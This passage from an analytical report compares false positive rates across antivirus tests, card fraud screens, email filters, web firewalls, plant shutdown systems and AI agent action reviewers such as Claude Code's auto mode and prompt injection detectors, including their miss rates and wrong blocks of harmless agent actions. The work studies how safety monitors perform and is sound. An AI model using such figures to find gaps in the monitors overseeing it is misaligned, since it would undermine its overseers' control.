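Vendors sometimes dispute the false alarms that AV-Comparatives reports. Some say that hardly any of their customers use the flagged program, that it is too new for their list of trusted software, or that no user has ever complained. Others say that the program has bugs, has an error in its licence agreement, or is only available in Chinese. Vendors also argue that a file must be malware because other products flag it. AV-Comparatives calls this copycat behaviour and says it is becoming more common.

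AV-Comparatives rejects most of the arguments vendors make for excusing false alarms. It says that if it accepted them consistently, vendors could justify flagging almost any clean program at some point. Its main argument is that a false alarm on a rare file can reveal a faulty detection rule that may later flag something important.

The vendors are right that a wrong block on a program with 50 users does less harm than one on a program with a million. *Guidelines to False Positive* (2018), from AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for security tests, also argues that false positives don't all affect users equally, and recommends sorting them by how critical they are. SE Labs' multipliers weight some false positives more heavily than others, but the largest multiplier is only five times the smallest, while a level 5 false alarm on AV-Comparatives' scale affects at least a thousand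 times as many people as a level 1 alarm.

The two laboratories' results can help answer whether false alarms on rare files predict false alarms on popular ones. Nine vendors had home products in both tests. Only TotalAV and Malwarebytes blocked anything legitimate in SE Labs' test. They had 19 and 23 false alarms in AV-Comparatives' test, more than most of the nine, which fits AV-Comparatives' argument.

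Panda had 54 false alarms at AV-Comparatives but allowed all 100 of SE Labs' legitimate items. This could be luck, since a product with a false positive rate of 1% would block none of 100 items about 37% of the time. Panda's false alarms may also mostly involve unusual software, in which case someone who uses only well-known programs would rarely notice them.

### Stricter rules for business products

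For business products, AV-Comparatives separates common business software from everything else. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) lists the conditions for certification in July:

- no false alarms on common business software
- no more than 125 false alarms on non-business software and uncommon files
- fewer than 50 false alarms on any clean software or websites during four months of tests with web-based attacks
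- a protection rate of at least 90% in both the malware test and the web-based test

Products must also avoid slowing the computer down too much, and vendors must fix any bugs the laboratory reports.

None of the 16 products had a false alarm on common business software. On other software, five products had five or fewer false alarms, while Elastic, ManageEngine and Trellix each had between 31 and 65. Elastic stopped 100% of 1,000 malware samples, ManageEngine 99.6% and Trellix 97.5%, although a temporary fault caused some of Trellix's misses. The five products with the fewest false alarms stopped between 99.3% and 99.6%, so again, products with more false alarms did not consistently stop more malware.

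The limit of 125 is much higher than the ten false alarms that consumer products can have without penalty, but AV-Comparatives warns against comparing its business and consumer results because the tests use different files and settings. For a company that writes its own software, the results for uncommon files matter more than the zeros for common ones.

In the business tests, vendors choose their products' settings but must keep them the same for all the business tests that year, so they can't use strict settings for malware and lenient ones for clean files. CrowdStrike set its product to the maximum, "Extra Aggressive", and ESET set its detection responses to "Aggressive". Each had between 16 and 30 false alarms on non-business software, as did K7, which kept its default settings.

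A customer who uses different settings will probably get different results. A company that ran CrowdStrike's product less aggressively might have fewer false alarms, but it couldn't count on the 99.7% malware protection rate from the test. According to AV-Comparatives, some business products come with all their protection features switched off, so an administrator has to configure them before they block anything.

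The vendors also quickly fixed the false alarms that AV-Comparatives found on non-business software. Customers who read the results later may therefore never see those errors, but they could see others that the clean set didn't trigger.

### AV-TEST's 1.5 million clean files

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, gives each product up to six points for protection, six for performance and six for usability, which mainly measures false positives. According to AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows*, the laboratory tests usability by visiting popular websites, scanning a large archive of harmless files, and installing and using common programs to see whether the product interferes.

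In March and April 2026, AV-TEST tested 16 business products with nearly 1.5 million harmless files, dozens of applications and 500 websites. Several products wrongly flagged one file, and there were no other false positives. One mistake in 1.5 million files is a rate of about 0.00007%. If the files were a random sample of what customers use, the true rate would probably be below 0.0003%.

AV-TEST takes its clean test files from an archive of known harmless software that it has built up over 15 years, so they aren't a random sample. Vendors may well have many of the same files on their own lists of trusted software. AV-TEST also removes ambiguous programs, such as remote administration and password recovery tools. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out software that security products are especially likely to flag by mistake.

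All 16 products received six points for usability, including those that had flagged a file. All 15 products tested in January and February also received six points in AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirussoftware for business users* (2026). A buyer therefore can't use the usability score to choose between these products.

Most of the 1.5 million files also never run during the test. Products usually just scan them, so this part of the test can't show whether a product would interfere with a running program. The installation test can, but it is far smaller. For one product from the security company Intego, AV-TEST lists 1,223,746 samples for the scan but only 20 and 36 for the checks on installing and using software. A product that made no mistakes on 36 programs could still have a false positive rate of up to about 8% on similar ones.

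### MITRE's tests of behaviour

Many attacks consist of steps that look harmless on their own, such as running a script or opening a remote connection. Administrators do these things every day, so a product that reacts to behaviour may interrupt their work even if it has never flagged a clean file.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tests this kind of detection in its ATT&CK Evaluations. Its staff imitate known attacker groups on a test network and record what each product detects or blocks. Until 2024, vendors had little reason to limit their alerts. Some products had issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario, according to *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, an article from the research firm Forrester.

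For the 2024 round, MITRE (2024) promised more attention to efficiency, including true and false positives. It mixed harmless activity into the attacks, tracked false positives and published each product's alert count. According to *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* by Palo Alto Networks, a participant, the detection phase had 20 harmless items and the protection phase had 30, too few to show that a false positive rate is low.

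Alert counts and false positives are separate measures. ThreatDown, another participant, says its product raised 504 alerts, compared with an average of more than 60,520 across 19 vendors. A few products with very high totals could account for most of that average. Many of the alerts may also have been correct but repetitive.

Vendors disagreed with MITRE about what a product should block. ESET objected that the 2024 protection tests mostly used isolated steps that weren't clearly malicious, and that blocking them could harm real customers. ESET had an interest in making this objection, since it admitted that its own product had gaps in these tests. But Forrester also considers it unrealistic to expect a product to block every step. One test involved collecting files into an archive and sending them elsewhere, which an employee might do for a good reason. Some of the misses may therefore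 have been sensible decisions not to block.

MITRE's 2025 evaluation included a protection test that consisted entirely of harmless activity. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Only 11 vendors took part, down from 19 the year before, and several major vendors did not, including Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks. MITRE also dropped a test in which an attacker tampered with the trust settings of a company's login system, because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration.

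MITRE doesn't rank the participants, so vendors can announce their own results. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives, and Forrester doesn't list it among the vendors that blocked harmless activity. Cybereason also claimed perfect detection and protection with no false positives, which conflicts with Forrester's account. Cybereason may have counted only part of the evaluation, so a buyer would need to check MITRE's published results for the test of harmless activity.

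## What false positive rates do other industries accept when they block automatically?

Industries have no common standard for an acceptable false positive rate (FPR), and some don't measure it at all. Banks often count false alarms per fraud caught, and plant engineers count needless shutdowns per year. Email testers reserve their top award for filters that block no legitimate mail, and website firewalls offer four levels of strictness. How many wrong blocks an industry tolerates depends largely on how common the harmful cases are, how much harm each error does and how easily someone can undo a block.

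### Card payments

Fraud teams usually describe wrong declines as a ratio of false alarms to frauds caught. A ratio of four to one means one flagged payment in five was fraudulent, which is a precision of 20%. The ratio doesn't show what share of legitimate purchases the bank stops.

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) gives one of the few published ratios of false positives to frauds caught at a real bank. The researchers used the risk scores that the Spanish bank BBVA's fraud system had given to about 1.85 million card transactions, and set the threshold to catch 89% of the fraud. At that threshold, the system caught about 38,000 frauds and flagged 289,124 legitimate purchases, or 7.6 for each fraud caught. That is a precision of 11.7% and an FPR of about 16%.

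The researchers chose the threshold and tested only cards that had suffered fraud at some point, so BBVA presumably didn't decline one legitimate purchase in six. Fraud made up 2.3% of the test transactions, compared with about one in 7,400 of the 900 million transactions in the full dataset. To keep the ratio at 7.6 to one across the full dataset, the system would need an FPR of about 0.09%, so two systems with the same ratio can have FPRs that differ by a factor of more than 170.

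Wedge and colleagues also estimated what each error costs the bank. They assumed that BBVA refunds every missed fraud in full and that half of wrongly declined purchases never go through on the same card, costing the bank its 1.75% fee. A wrong decline thus costs the bank an average of 0.875% of the purchase amount, while missing a fraud of the same size costs about 114 times as much. Under the expected-cost rule, the bank should decline any purchase with more than about a 0.9% chance of being fraud. But these assumptions leave out the merchant's lost sale and any customers who stop using the card, so they understate the cost of wrong declines.

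A bank that only minimises false positives can lose more money overall. The researchers' own model cut them by 81% at about the same detection rate, but the frauds it missed were much larger, so the estimated cost of false positives and missed fraud combined rose from €444,560 to €678,283. When the researchers gave more weight to large payments, the model flagged 133,254 legitimate purchases instead of 53,592, and the total cost fell to €255,066.

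Fraud is much more common in online and telephone purchases than in shops. According to Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, fraud in the European Economic Area in 2023 made up 0.007% of spending when the card was present and 0.103% when it wasn't. If a bank there accepted the same number of wrong declines per fraud caught in both settings, its false positive rate could be roughly 15 times higher for remote purchases. These fraud rates probably understate attempted fraud, since they exclude fraudulent payments that banks blocked.

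No good figure seems to exist for the share of legitimate purchases that banks decline. No central bank appears to publish one, and industry percentages tend to come from consultancies and companies that sell fraud screening. Banks may not know the true figure themselves, because cardholders usually complain about fraud the bank missed but may just pay with another card when a legitimate purchase is declined.

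The easiest remedy for a wrongly declined payment is to pay another way. The customer can also try again or confirm the purchase with the bank, but the merchant loses the sale if the customer gives up.

### Email

Email filters usually move suspected spam to a separate folder or hold it in a quarantine that the recipient or an administrator can search. A wrong block is then easy to undo if someone looks there in time. Filters can also reject a message outright, and the sender may then have to find another way to reach the recipient.

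In May 2026, the testing organisation Virus Bulletin sent 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters through 11 email filters. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports that eight of the filters blocked no legitimate emails or newsletters while catching at least 99.89% of the spam. The table shows one of those eight and the other three filters.

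| Filter | Legitimate emails blocked | FPR | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 0 | 0% | 99.99% |
| Zoho Mail | 0 | 0% | 99.39% |
| Rspamd Premium | 2 | 0.17% | 92.96% |
| Rspamd (open source) | 39 | 3.31% | 68.01% |

A filter that blocked none of the 1,177 emails could still have an FPR of up to about 0.25%. At that rate, someone who receives 40 legitimate emails a day would lose one to the spam folder every ten days. The published results may also make the industry look better than it is, because about half of the tested products took part privately and their results were not published.

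Virus Bulletin ranks the filters by a single score:

Final score = spam catch rate − 5 × weighted FPR

A wrongly blocked newsletter counts one fifth as much as a wrongly blocked ordinary email. A filter needs a score of at least 98 to earn the basic certification, so even if it caught all the spam, it could block no more than four of the 1,177 legitimate emails. The higher award allows a filter to block none of those emails and at most 2.5% of the newsletters. Zoho Mail missed that award because it blocked two newsletters, or 3.8%, and caught slightly too little spam.

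The score penalises wrong blocks more heavily than the multiplier of five suggests. One wrongly blocked email lowers the score by 0.42 points, about as much as 410 missed spam messages at 0.001 points each. The difference is this large mainly because the test contains 82 times as much spam as legitimate mail.

That seems reasonable for unwanted advertising, which takes a second to delete, but less so for phishing. Răileanu and Luca describe an attack in which criminals sent a fake warning about an internet domain through the notification system of Jira, a tool many companies use to track work. The message came from Jira's own servers, so a filter that blocked everything from them would also have stopped genuine work notifications.

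Email filters have more time to decide than card systems. A bank has to approve or decline a purchase almost immediately, but Virus Bulletin's basic certification allows a filter to take up to ten minutes over some legitimate messages, a delay few people notice in their inbox.

Virus Bulletin's results come from a controlled test, and there doesn't seem to be an independent figure for how much legitimate mail the big email services send to spam folders in everyday use.

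### Website firewalls

A web application firewall checks the requests that visitors send to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. One common attack is SQL injection, where someone types database commands into a form or web address to steal or change data. Missing an attack can expose a whole customer database, while blocking a legitimate request may stop someone from logging in or placing an order.

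Many of these firewalls use the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free set of rules from the security foundation OWASP. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) lists products from Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare among those that build on it. Each matching rule adds two to five points to a request's score, and the firewall blocks the request when the score reaches a threshold. The CRS project recommends a threshold of five, so one match with a highest-severity rule is enough to block a request.

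Operators also choose one of four "paranoia levels", which determine how many rules are active. Each level includes all the rules of the levels below it, so raising the level at a fixed threshold can only add blocks, some right and some wrong. The CRS project's *Paranoia Levels* describes the expected false positives in words instead of percentages:

- Level 1 should hardly ever cause a false alarm and suits any website.
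- Level 2 is for sites that handle real user data, such as online shops, and operators should expect some false positives.
- Level 3 is for sites such as online banks and causes many false positives.
- Level 4 protects an organisation's most valuable systems and flags a lot of legitimate traffic.

In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) measured the tradeoff on 5,000 SQL injection attacks and 5,000 harmless requests. They ran ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, with the SQL injection rules from each level and adjusted the points threshold until the FPR was 1%. They also trained a simple statistical model to choose the number of points for each rule.

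| Paranoia level | SQL injection rules active | Detection at 1% FPR, standard points | Detection at 1% FPR, learned points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.5% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.6% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.6% | 99.4% |

With the standard points, the stricter levels caught fewer attacks at the same FPR because their additional rules also match harmless requests. To keep the FPR at 1%, the researchers had to raise the threshold, which let through attacks that matched only a few rules. With the learned points, the additional rules were still useful. The model gave little or no weight to rules that didn't help, and subtracted points for some that were more common in harmless requests.

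Moving from level 1 to level 2 is therefore a poor trade-off unless the operator also tunes the rules. This usually means adding exclusions, each of which turns off a rule for one page or form field where it keeps causing false positives. Scano and colleagues tested the rules without any exclusions, so a well-tuned firewall should do better than the standard results in the table. The CRS project estimates that tuning could take many weeks at level 4, and warns that people who don't do it may end up switching the rules off completely.

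As with audit mode in Windows, operators can first run the rules of a higher paranoia level without blocking, then write exclusions for the false alarms in the log. The CRS project has also moved rules out of the default level because of complaints about false positives, according to its *what are the paranoia levels*.

Even a false positive rate of 1% is too high for most websites. If a visitor sends 50 harmless requests and the errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that the firewall blocks at least one. The visitor usually can't override the block and has to wait for the operator to fix the rule.

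Detection at the default level also depends on the attacks. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), ModSecurity at level 1 caught 792 of 901 SQL injection attempts from an automated attack tool, or 87.9%. No reliable figure seems to exist for how often firewalls at each level block real visitors. *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018) cites a false positive rate close to 40% in some cases, but that figure is old and second-hand, and is a poor guide to a typical website today.

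### Safety shutdown systems

Oil platforms and chemical plants have automatic systems that stop a process when it becomes dangerous. If the pressure in a pipeline rises too high, for example, the system closes a valve. A miss could lead to an explosion. A wrong block, which engineers call a spurious trip, shuts down a process that was running safely.

Engineers specify the two errors separately. The probability of failure on demand is the miss rate, the chance that the system doesn't act when it is needed. The spurious trip rate is the number of needless shutdowns per year. An FPR would be awkward because the system monitors the process continuously, so there is no natural number of harmless actions to divide by. Checking the pressure ten times as often would make the FPR ten times lower, even though the plant would have just as many needless shutdowns.

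According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, the safety standard IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate the rate of spurious trips, or needless shutdowns, and consider it when they choose a design, but it doesn't specify how. There is therefore no general limit to compare with the FPRs of other industries. The standard IEC 61508 classifies a needless shutdown as a safe failure, while OREDA, a source of reliability data for the offshore industry, classifies it as critical because it stops production.

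Needless shutdowns can be dangerous as well as expensive. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, say these shutdowns can cause lost production, stress on equipment and hazards when the process restarts.

### How two-out-of-three voting works

Installing two sensors and shutting down if either detects a problem makes a miss less likely. But needless shutdowns become about twice as common, because a false signal from either sensor stops the process. Two-out-of-three voting uses three sensors and shuts the process down only if at least two detect a problem.

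Let λ be the number of false signals each sensor gives per year, and τ the time it takes to repair a faulty sensor, in years. Three sensors give 3λ false signals a year between them. The chance that one of the other two also gives a false signal before the repair is finished is about 2λτ, so if the faults are independent:

Needless shutdowns per year ≈ 3λ × 2λτ = 6λ²τ

A miss requires at least two of the three sensors to fail to detect the problem. If each does so with probability m, there are three possible pairs, so:

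Probability of a miss ≈ 3m²

Both formulas are approximations that work when the probabilities are small. In practice, some faults affect all the sensors at once, such as a loss of their shared power supply. If β is the share of false signals with a common cause, the first formula becomes:

Needless shutdowns per year ≈ 6((1 − β)λ)²τ + βλ

The table compares four sensor arrangements, assuming that each sensor gives one false signal every ten years, takes three days to repair, and has a 1% chance of missing a real problem. The third column shows how common causes affect needless shutdowns.

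| Sensors that must detect a problem | Average time between needless shutdowns, independent faults | The same, if 5% of false signals have a common cause | Chance of a miss, independent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10 years | 10 years | 1% |
| Either of two | 5 years | 5 years | 0.01% |
| Both of two | about 6,100 years | 194 years | 2% |
| Two of three | about 2,000 years | 184 years | 0.03% |

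Two-out-of-three voting makes both needless shutdowns and misses much rarer than a single sensor does, because it uses more information. Requiring two sensors to agree prevents slightly more needless shutdowns than two-out-of-three voting, but it makes a miss about twice as likely as with one sensor.

Voting helps less when several sensors can fail from a common cause. With independent faults, voting makes needless shutdowns about 200 times rarer than with a single sensor, but if just 5% of false signals have a common cause, it makes them about 18 times rarer. Common causes also make misses more likely than the table shows. The share of failures with a common cause is hard to estimate because few researchers outside the nuclear industry have studied such failures systematically, according to *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*.

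Voting doesn't help if all the sensors correctly detect something harmless. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a welding flame, which a fire detection system may treat as a real fire. Adding more sensors of the same kind wouldn't prevent the resulting shutdown.

### Why the accepted rates differ

The base rate explains much of the difference between cards and email. The open-source version of Rspamd blocked 3.3% of legitimate emails, but 99.9% of its blocks were correct because nearly 99% of the messages in the test were spam. If BBVA had used a system with the same false positive and detection rates on all 900 million transactions, it would have wrongly declined about 360 purchases for every fraud it caught.

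The acceptable FPR also depends on volume. BBVA's data covered roughly 825,000 transactions a day, so an FPR of 0.1% would mean more than 800 wrong declines daily. Virus Bulletin's test included about 74 legitimate emails a day, so the same FPR would mean about one wrong block every two weeks. A bank therefore needs a much lower FPR than a small office's email filter does to keep complaints manageable.

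Which error is worse can differ by industry. For BBVA, missing a fraudulent payment is far more expensive than blocking a legitimate one, while Virus Bulletin's score penalizes blocking a legitimate email more than letting spam through. This helps explain why a bank might decline many payments that are probably legitimate, while an email filter needs to be almost certain before it blocks a message.

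How easily someone can recover depends partly on whether they know about the block. A shopper finds out immediately that a card payment has failed and can often pay another way. An email in a spam folder is easier to recover in principle, but the recipient may not know it exists until a deadline has passed. Staff at a chemical plant know about a needless shutdown, but restarting the process can be dangerous, so it can be worth paying for three sensors to prevent such shutdowns.

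## How can rates from different tools and industries be compared?

The email filter Rspamd Premium wrongly blocked 0.17% of legitimate emails in Virus Bulletin's test, and Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in Anthropic's. These figures don't show which system gets in people's way more, because someone who receives 40 emails a day may have a coding agent that makes several hundred tool calls. You can rank two false positive rates (FPRs) directly only if they match on six points:

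- the unit, such as a file, a command, a session or a user
- the denominator, meaning which harmless units the tester divided by
- the source of the harmless cases
- the rule for calling a block wrong
- the detection rate at the same threshold
- what happens after a block

Published rates rarely match on all six. A rate can be converted to a different unit or denominator if the right counts are available, but comparing rates measured on different sets of harmless cases usually requires repeating the test.

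### How the denominator changes a rate

In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the reviewer denied seven actions, which were 0.97% of the actions it reviewed but only 0.07% of all actions. Some of those denials may have been correct. Trębacz and colleagues report approval rates of 99.1% for reviewed actions and 99.93% for all actions.

Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 harmless actions a day. System A has a sandbox, so only 7.2% of its actions reach a reviewer with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.97%. System B reviews every action with an FPR of 0.4%.

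| | Actions reviewed per day | FPR on reviewed actions | Wrong blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 72 | 0.97% | 0.7 |
| System B | 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 |

System A has more than twice the false positive rate of System B but wrongly blocks about one-sixth as many actions. System A still may not be better, because its reviewer can't stop a harmful action that stays inside the sandbox.

The reviewed actions may also be harder to judge. According to OpenAI, the requests that reach its reviewer include blocked network connections and edits outside the permitted folders. A reviewer that also checked thousands of routine file reads would probably have a lower FPR without being any better at the difficult cases.

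Rates are also hard to compare when a system judges only some of the test cases. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares a biosecurity filter for genetic designs with several AI models. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged only 66 of the 100 harmless cases and wrongly flagged 12, an FPR of 18.2%. The filter also wrongly flagged 12, but it judged all 100, so its FPR was 12.0%.

Detection rates have the same weakness because they depend on which cases are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 engaged with 29 of the 100 cases it should have flagged and caught 11. Its detection rate is 38% if only the cases it engaged with are counted, but 11% if all 100 are.

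*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites auto mode's miss rates of 17% and 81% together. The 81% includes actions that never reached the classifier, but leaving them out lowers it only to about 70%, so counting them explains little of the gap between the two rates.

### What a share of sessions can reveal

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial by auto mode. If sessions are equally long and denials are independent, the denial rate per action is:

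Denial rate per action = 1 − (1 − share of sessions with a denial)^(1 ÷ reviewed actions per session)

Gusto's number of reviewed actions per session isn't public, but three collections of agent sessions give a plausible range. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers cloud agents on GitHub, which averaged 45.6 tool calls per session, and 37.4% of those calls were shell interaction. *TraceDance* (2026) found an average of 52.4 calls in Claude Code sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected 2 million calls from almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents, or roughly 111 per session.

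| Assumed number of reviewed actions per session | Denial rate per action if 10% of sessions have a denial |
|---|---|
| 17 (only the shell calls in AgentLogs) | 0.62% |
| 46 (all calls in AgentLogs) | 0.23% |
| 52 (all calls in TraceDance) | 0.20% |
| 111 (all calls in SWE-chat) | 0.09% |

The results differ by a factor of more than six. The FPR could be lower than these results because they include correct denials. It could also be higher if the affected sessions had several denials each. With three each, the average would be 0.3 denials per session, and the denial rate for sessions of 52 actions would be 0.58% instead of 0.20%. Gusto's 10% is therefore compatible with auto mode's published FPR of 0.4% but doesn't confirm it.

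Differences in session length also make it hard to compare companies. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he works in twenty-minute bursts, while an agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. At a denial rate of 0.2% per action, about 10% of 52-action sessions would have at least one denial, compared with 63% of 500-action sessions.

A share of sessions is still useful for tracking one team over time, as long as its sessions stay about the same length. If Gusto's share jumped from 10% to 30% in a week, the cause could be a change in the reviewer, the agent or the work. To calculate an FPR, Gusto would have to count the harmless actions that auto mode reviewed and check whether each denial was right. The same engineer said it made sense when auto mode stopped him, but he is one person in a customer story published by the vendor.

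Researchers can make false positive rates easier to compare by reporting them in more than one unit. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which evaluates prompt injection detectors, reports the share of harmless tool outputs that each detector flags. For one of its test sets, it also reports the share of tasks with at least one flagged output, which is closer to what a user would notice.

### Harmless cases, labels and thresholds

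Even when two tests use the same unit and denominator, the choice of harmless cases can decide the result. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested the detector LLM Guard on harmless prompts that contained attack-like language. At an FPR of 1%, LLM Guard caught no attacks, and at 5% it caught 0.29% of them. A customer whose users often discuss security might have similar trouble, even if the detector did well on ordinary conversations.

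The definition of a wrong block matters most when a system enforces a fixed policy. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense*, the documentation for a product that checks AI agents' tool calls, describes a list of tools that an agent may never use. The product flags any call to a listed tool, even if the agent's reason is harmless. A tester would count that flag as a false positive when judging whether the action was harmful, but not when judging whether the product followed the policy.

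Two equally good detectors can look different if their thresholds differ. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) trained one type of prompt injection detector five times and chose the threshold with the best F1 score each time. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The paper ran other developers' detectors at their default threshold of 0.5, so it compares FPRs and detection rates only within each group.

*Gate AI* (2026) compares detectors at the same FPR by adjusting its own detector's threshold on each dataset until the FPR matches the one a competitor published. When a competitor published no FPR, *Gate AI* assumes 1%. That assumption is a weak basis for ranking the two detectors, because the competitor's actual FPR could have been 0.1% or 5%. *Gate AI* also acknowledges that choosing the threshold on the test data makes its own detector look slightly better.

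The FPR and the detection rate should also come from the same version of the system. Combining the 89% detection rate that Anthropic published in August 2026 with auto mode's earlier FPR of 0.4% could give a misleadingly good result, because the company had changed the reviewer in between.

### Converting rates to common quantities

Rates from different industries are easier to compare after you convert them into quantities that mean the same thing everywhere. There are three steps:

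1. **Wrong blocks per user per day** = harmless actions reviewed per user per day × FPR
2. **Wrong blocks per harmful action stopped** = wrong blocks per user per day ÷ (harmful actions reviewed per user per day × detection rate)
3. **Time lost per harmful action stopped** = wrong blocks per harmful action stopped × time lost per wrong block

The number of actions in step 1 must cover the same actions as the FPR's denominator. If the FPR covers only reviewed actions, the count should include only those. Step 2 requires the base rate, which is often unknown, and step 3 requires specifying whose time is lost.

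The procedure can't correct for harmless cases that were unusually easy or for a generous definition of a correct block. It also can't produce an answer when data is missing. You can fill a gap with an assumption, but you should label it and try other values. If there is no reasonable basis for an assumption, the calculation should stop.

### Three conversions

Suppose a developer runs ten Claude Code sessions a day. At 52.4 tool calls per session, that is 524 calls. If only shell calls reach Claude Code's reviewer, and they make up the same share of calls as in AgentLogs, the reviewer checks about 196 actions a day. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of these actions is harmful.

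The time lost per wrong block has to be estimated from separate sources. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an experimental reviewer for coding agents that takes a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. According to *TraceLab* (2026), the average tool call in its recordings of Claude and Codex agents lasted 16.8 seconds. One extra review and one extra tool call would therefore take about 20 seconds, not counting the time the agent spends deciding what to try instead.

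For an endpoint product, the AV-Comparatives test can't be used to complete step 1, because the size of its clean set is unknown. SE Labs' smaller test can be used for Malwarebytes, which had a false positive rate of 3% and a detection rate of 99%. The calculation assumes that the 3% applies to unfamiliar programs and that a user tries one a week.

Suppose BBVA's payment screen kept its detection rate of 89%, and its ratio of 7.6 legitimate purchases flagged for every fraud caught, across all the bank's cards. Its FPR would have to be about 0.09%, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that each customer makes one purchase a day and loses five minutes to a wrong decline.

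| | Claude Code's reviewer | Malwarebytes | BBVA's fraud screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.4% | 3% | 0.09% (assumed) |
| Detection rate | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Harmless actions per user | 196 a day (assumed) | 1 new program a week (assumed) | 1 purchase a day (assumed) |
| Harmful share | 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | unknown | 1 in 7,400 |
| Wrong blocks per user per day | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.0009 |
| Wrong blocks per harmful action stopped | 4.8 | unknown | 7.6 (assumed) |
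| Time lost per wrong block | 20 seconds (assumed) | unknown | 5 minutes (assumed) |
| Time lost per harmful action stopped | 96 seconds | unknown | 38 minutes |

Malwarebytes has the highest FPR of the three, but under these assumptions its user gets a wrong block only about once every 33 weeks. The developer gets one almost every day, and the cardholder gets one about once every three years. We can't take the calculation for Malwarebytes further because we don't know how often a typical home user encounters malware. The time lost is also hard to guess, since a wrong block could take a minute to fix by restoring a program or, as with McAfee in 2010, days of repairs.

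The estimate of 0.8 wrong blocks a day for the developer assumes that all 10,000 tool calls in Anthropic's test went to the reviewer, but Anthropic didn't make this clear. If the test included calls that skip the reviewer, the FPR of 0.4% would apply to all 524 of the developer's daily calls. The developer would then have 2.1 wrong blocks a day, or about 13 for each harmful action stopped.

The comparison between the reviewer and the fraud screen is even less certain, because nobody knows how often agents attempt something harmful. If one reviewed action in 10,000 were harmful, instead of one in 1,000, the reviewer would make 48 wrong blocks for each harmful action stopped. That ratio would be lower than BBVA's 7.6 only if more than about one reviewed action in 1,600 were harmful.

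The times in the last row aren't equivalent either. A coding agent can lose 20 seconds while its user does something else, but a shopper has to wait at the till. The five minutes also don't include the sale the merchant may lose. The agent's delay would vary widely around its average, with most retries almost instant and a few slow. In *TraceLab*, 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second, while the 4.9% that lasted more than a minute accounted for 92% of the total time.

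Harmless actions that the reviewer allows also have to wait for its decision. At 3.2 seconds each, 196 reviews would take more than ten minutes a day, compared with about 16 seconds for the wrong blocks. Claude Code's reviewer clears most actions with a one-word answer, so it may well be faster, but even half a second per review would add up to 98 seconds. A faster reviewer may therefore save agents more time than one with a lower FPR.

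### A vendor's claim of "below 0.5%"

In its advice on introducing the product that checks agents' tool calls, Lakera says customers typically see a false positive rate below 0.5% "at production scale, with calibration". The claim doesn't cover most of the six points, though the rate sounds similar to auto mode's 0.4%.

The page doesn't say whether the rate is per tool call, per request or per conversation. Lakera's *Baselining Performance Metrics* uses the standard definition of a false positive rate and counts inputs. In its example, three of 950 harmless prompts are flagged (0.32%). If the newer claim also counts individual checks, an agent that needs two checks per step could have a false positive rate of nearly 1% per step.

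**Harmless cases and labels.** The cases apparently come from customers' own traffic after Lakera has calibrated the product for them. This is more realistic than an artificial test, but we don't know how many customers or actions the claim covers. Lakera asks customers to report false positives. If the rate relies on those reports, it leaves out mistakes nobody noticed.

**Detection rate and threshold.** Lakera gives no detection rate alongside the claim. Its detector for dangerous tool calls is still in beta and is set to favour few false positives over catching every marginal case. Lakera's *Policies* describes four levels of strictness for its filters, from L1, with "very few false positives, if any", to L4, the default, with more false positives and very few misses. Lakera doesn't specify which level the claim applies to. In its evaluation guide, it advises customers not to test with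 the strictest default policy, so someone who leaves the settings unchanged may well see a higher false positive rate than the one claimed.

A false positive rate of 0.5% could mean wrong blocks, extra questions for users or entries in a log, depending on the product's mode and the customer's software. In Detect mode, the product only logs what it finds. In Enforce mode, it flags the action, and the customer's software can block it, ask the user or do nothing.

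Lakera has also published lower figures. According to the evaluation guide, a successful trial typically achieves about 0.1% on the customer's production data. In a 2025 product announcement, Lakera reported rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%" after tuning its models to individual applications. Its sales page, *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, lists 0.16% without explaining how the company measured it. These figures may describe different products and settings, so they don't necessarily conflict. But a customer with 1,000 harmless checks a day would average one wrong flag a day at 0.1% and five at 0.5%.

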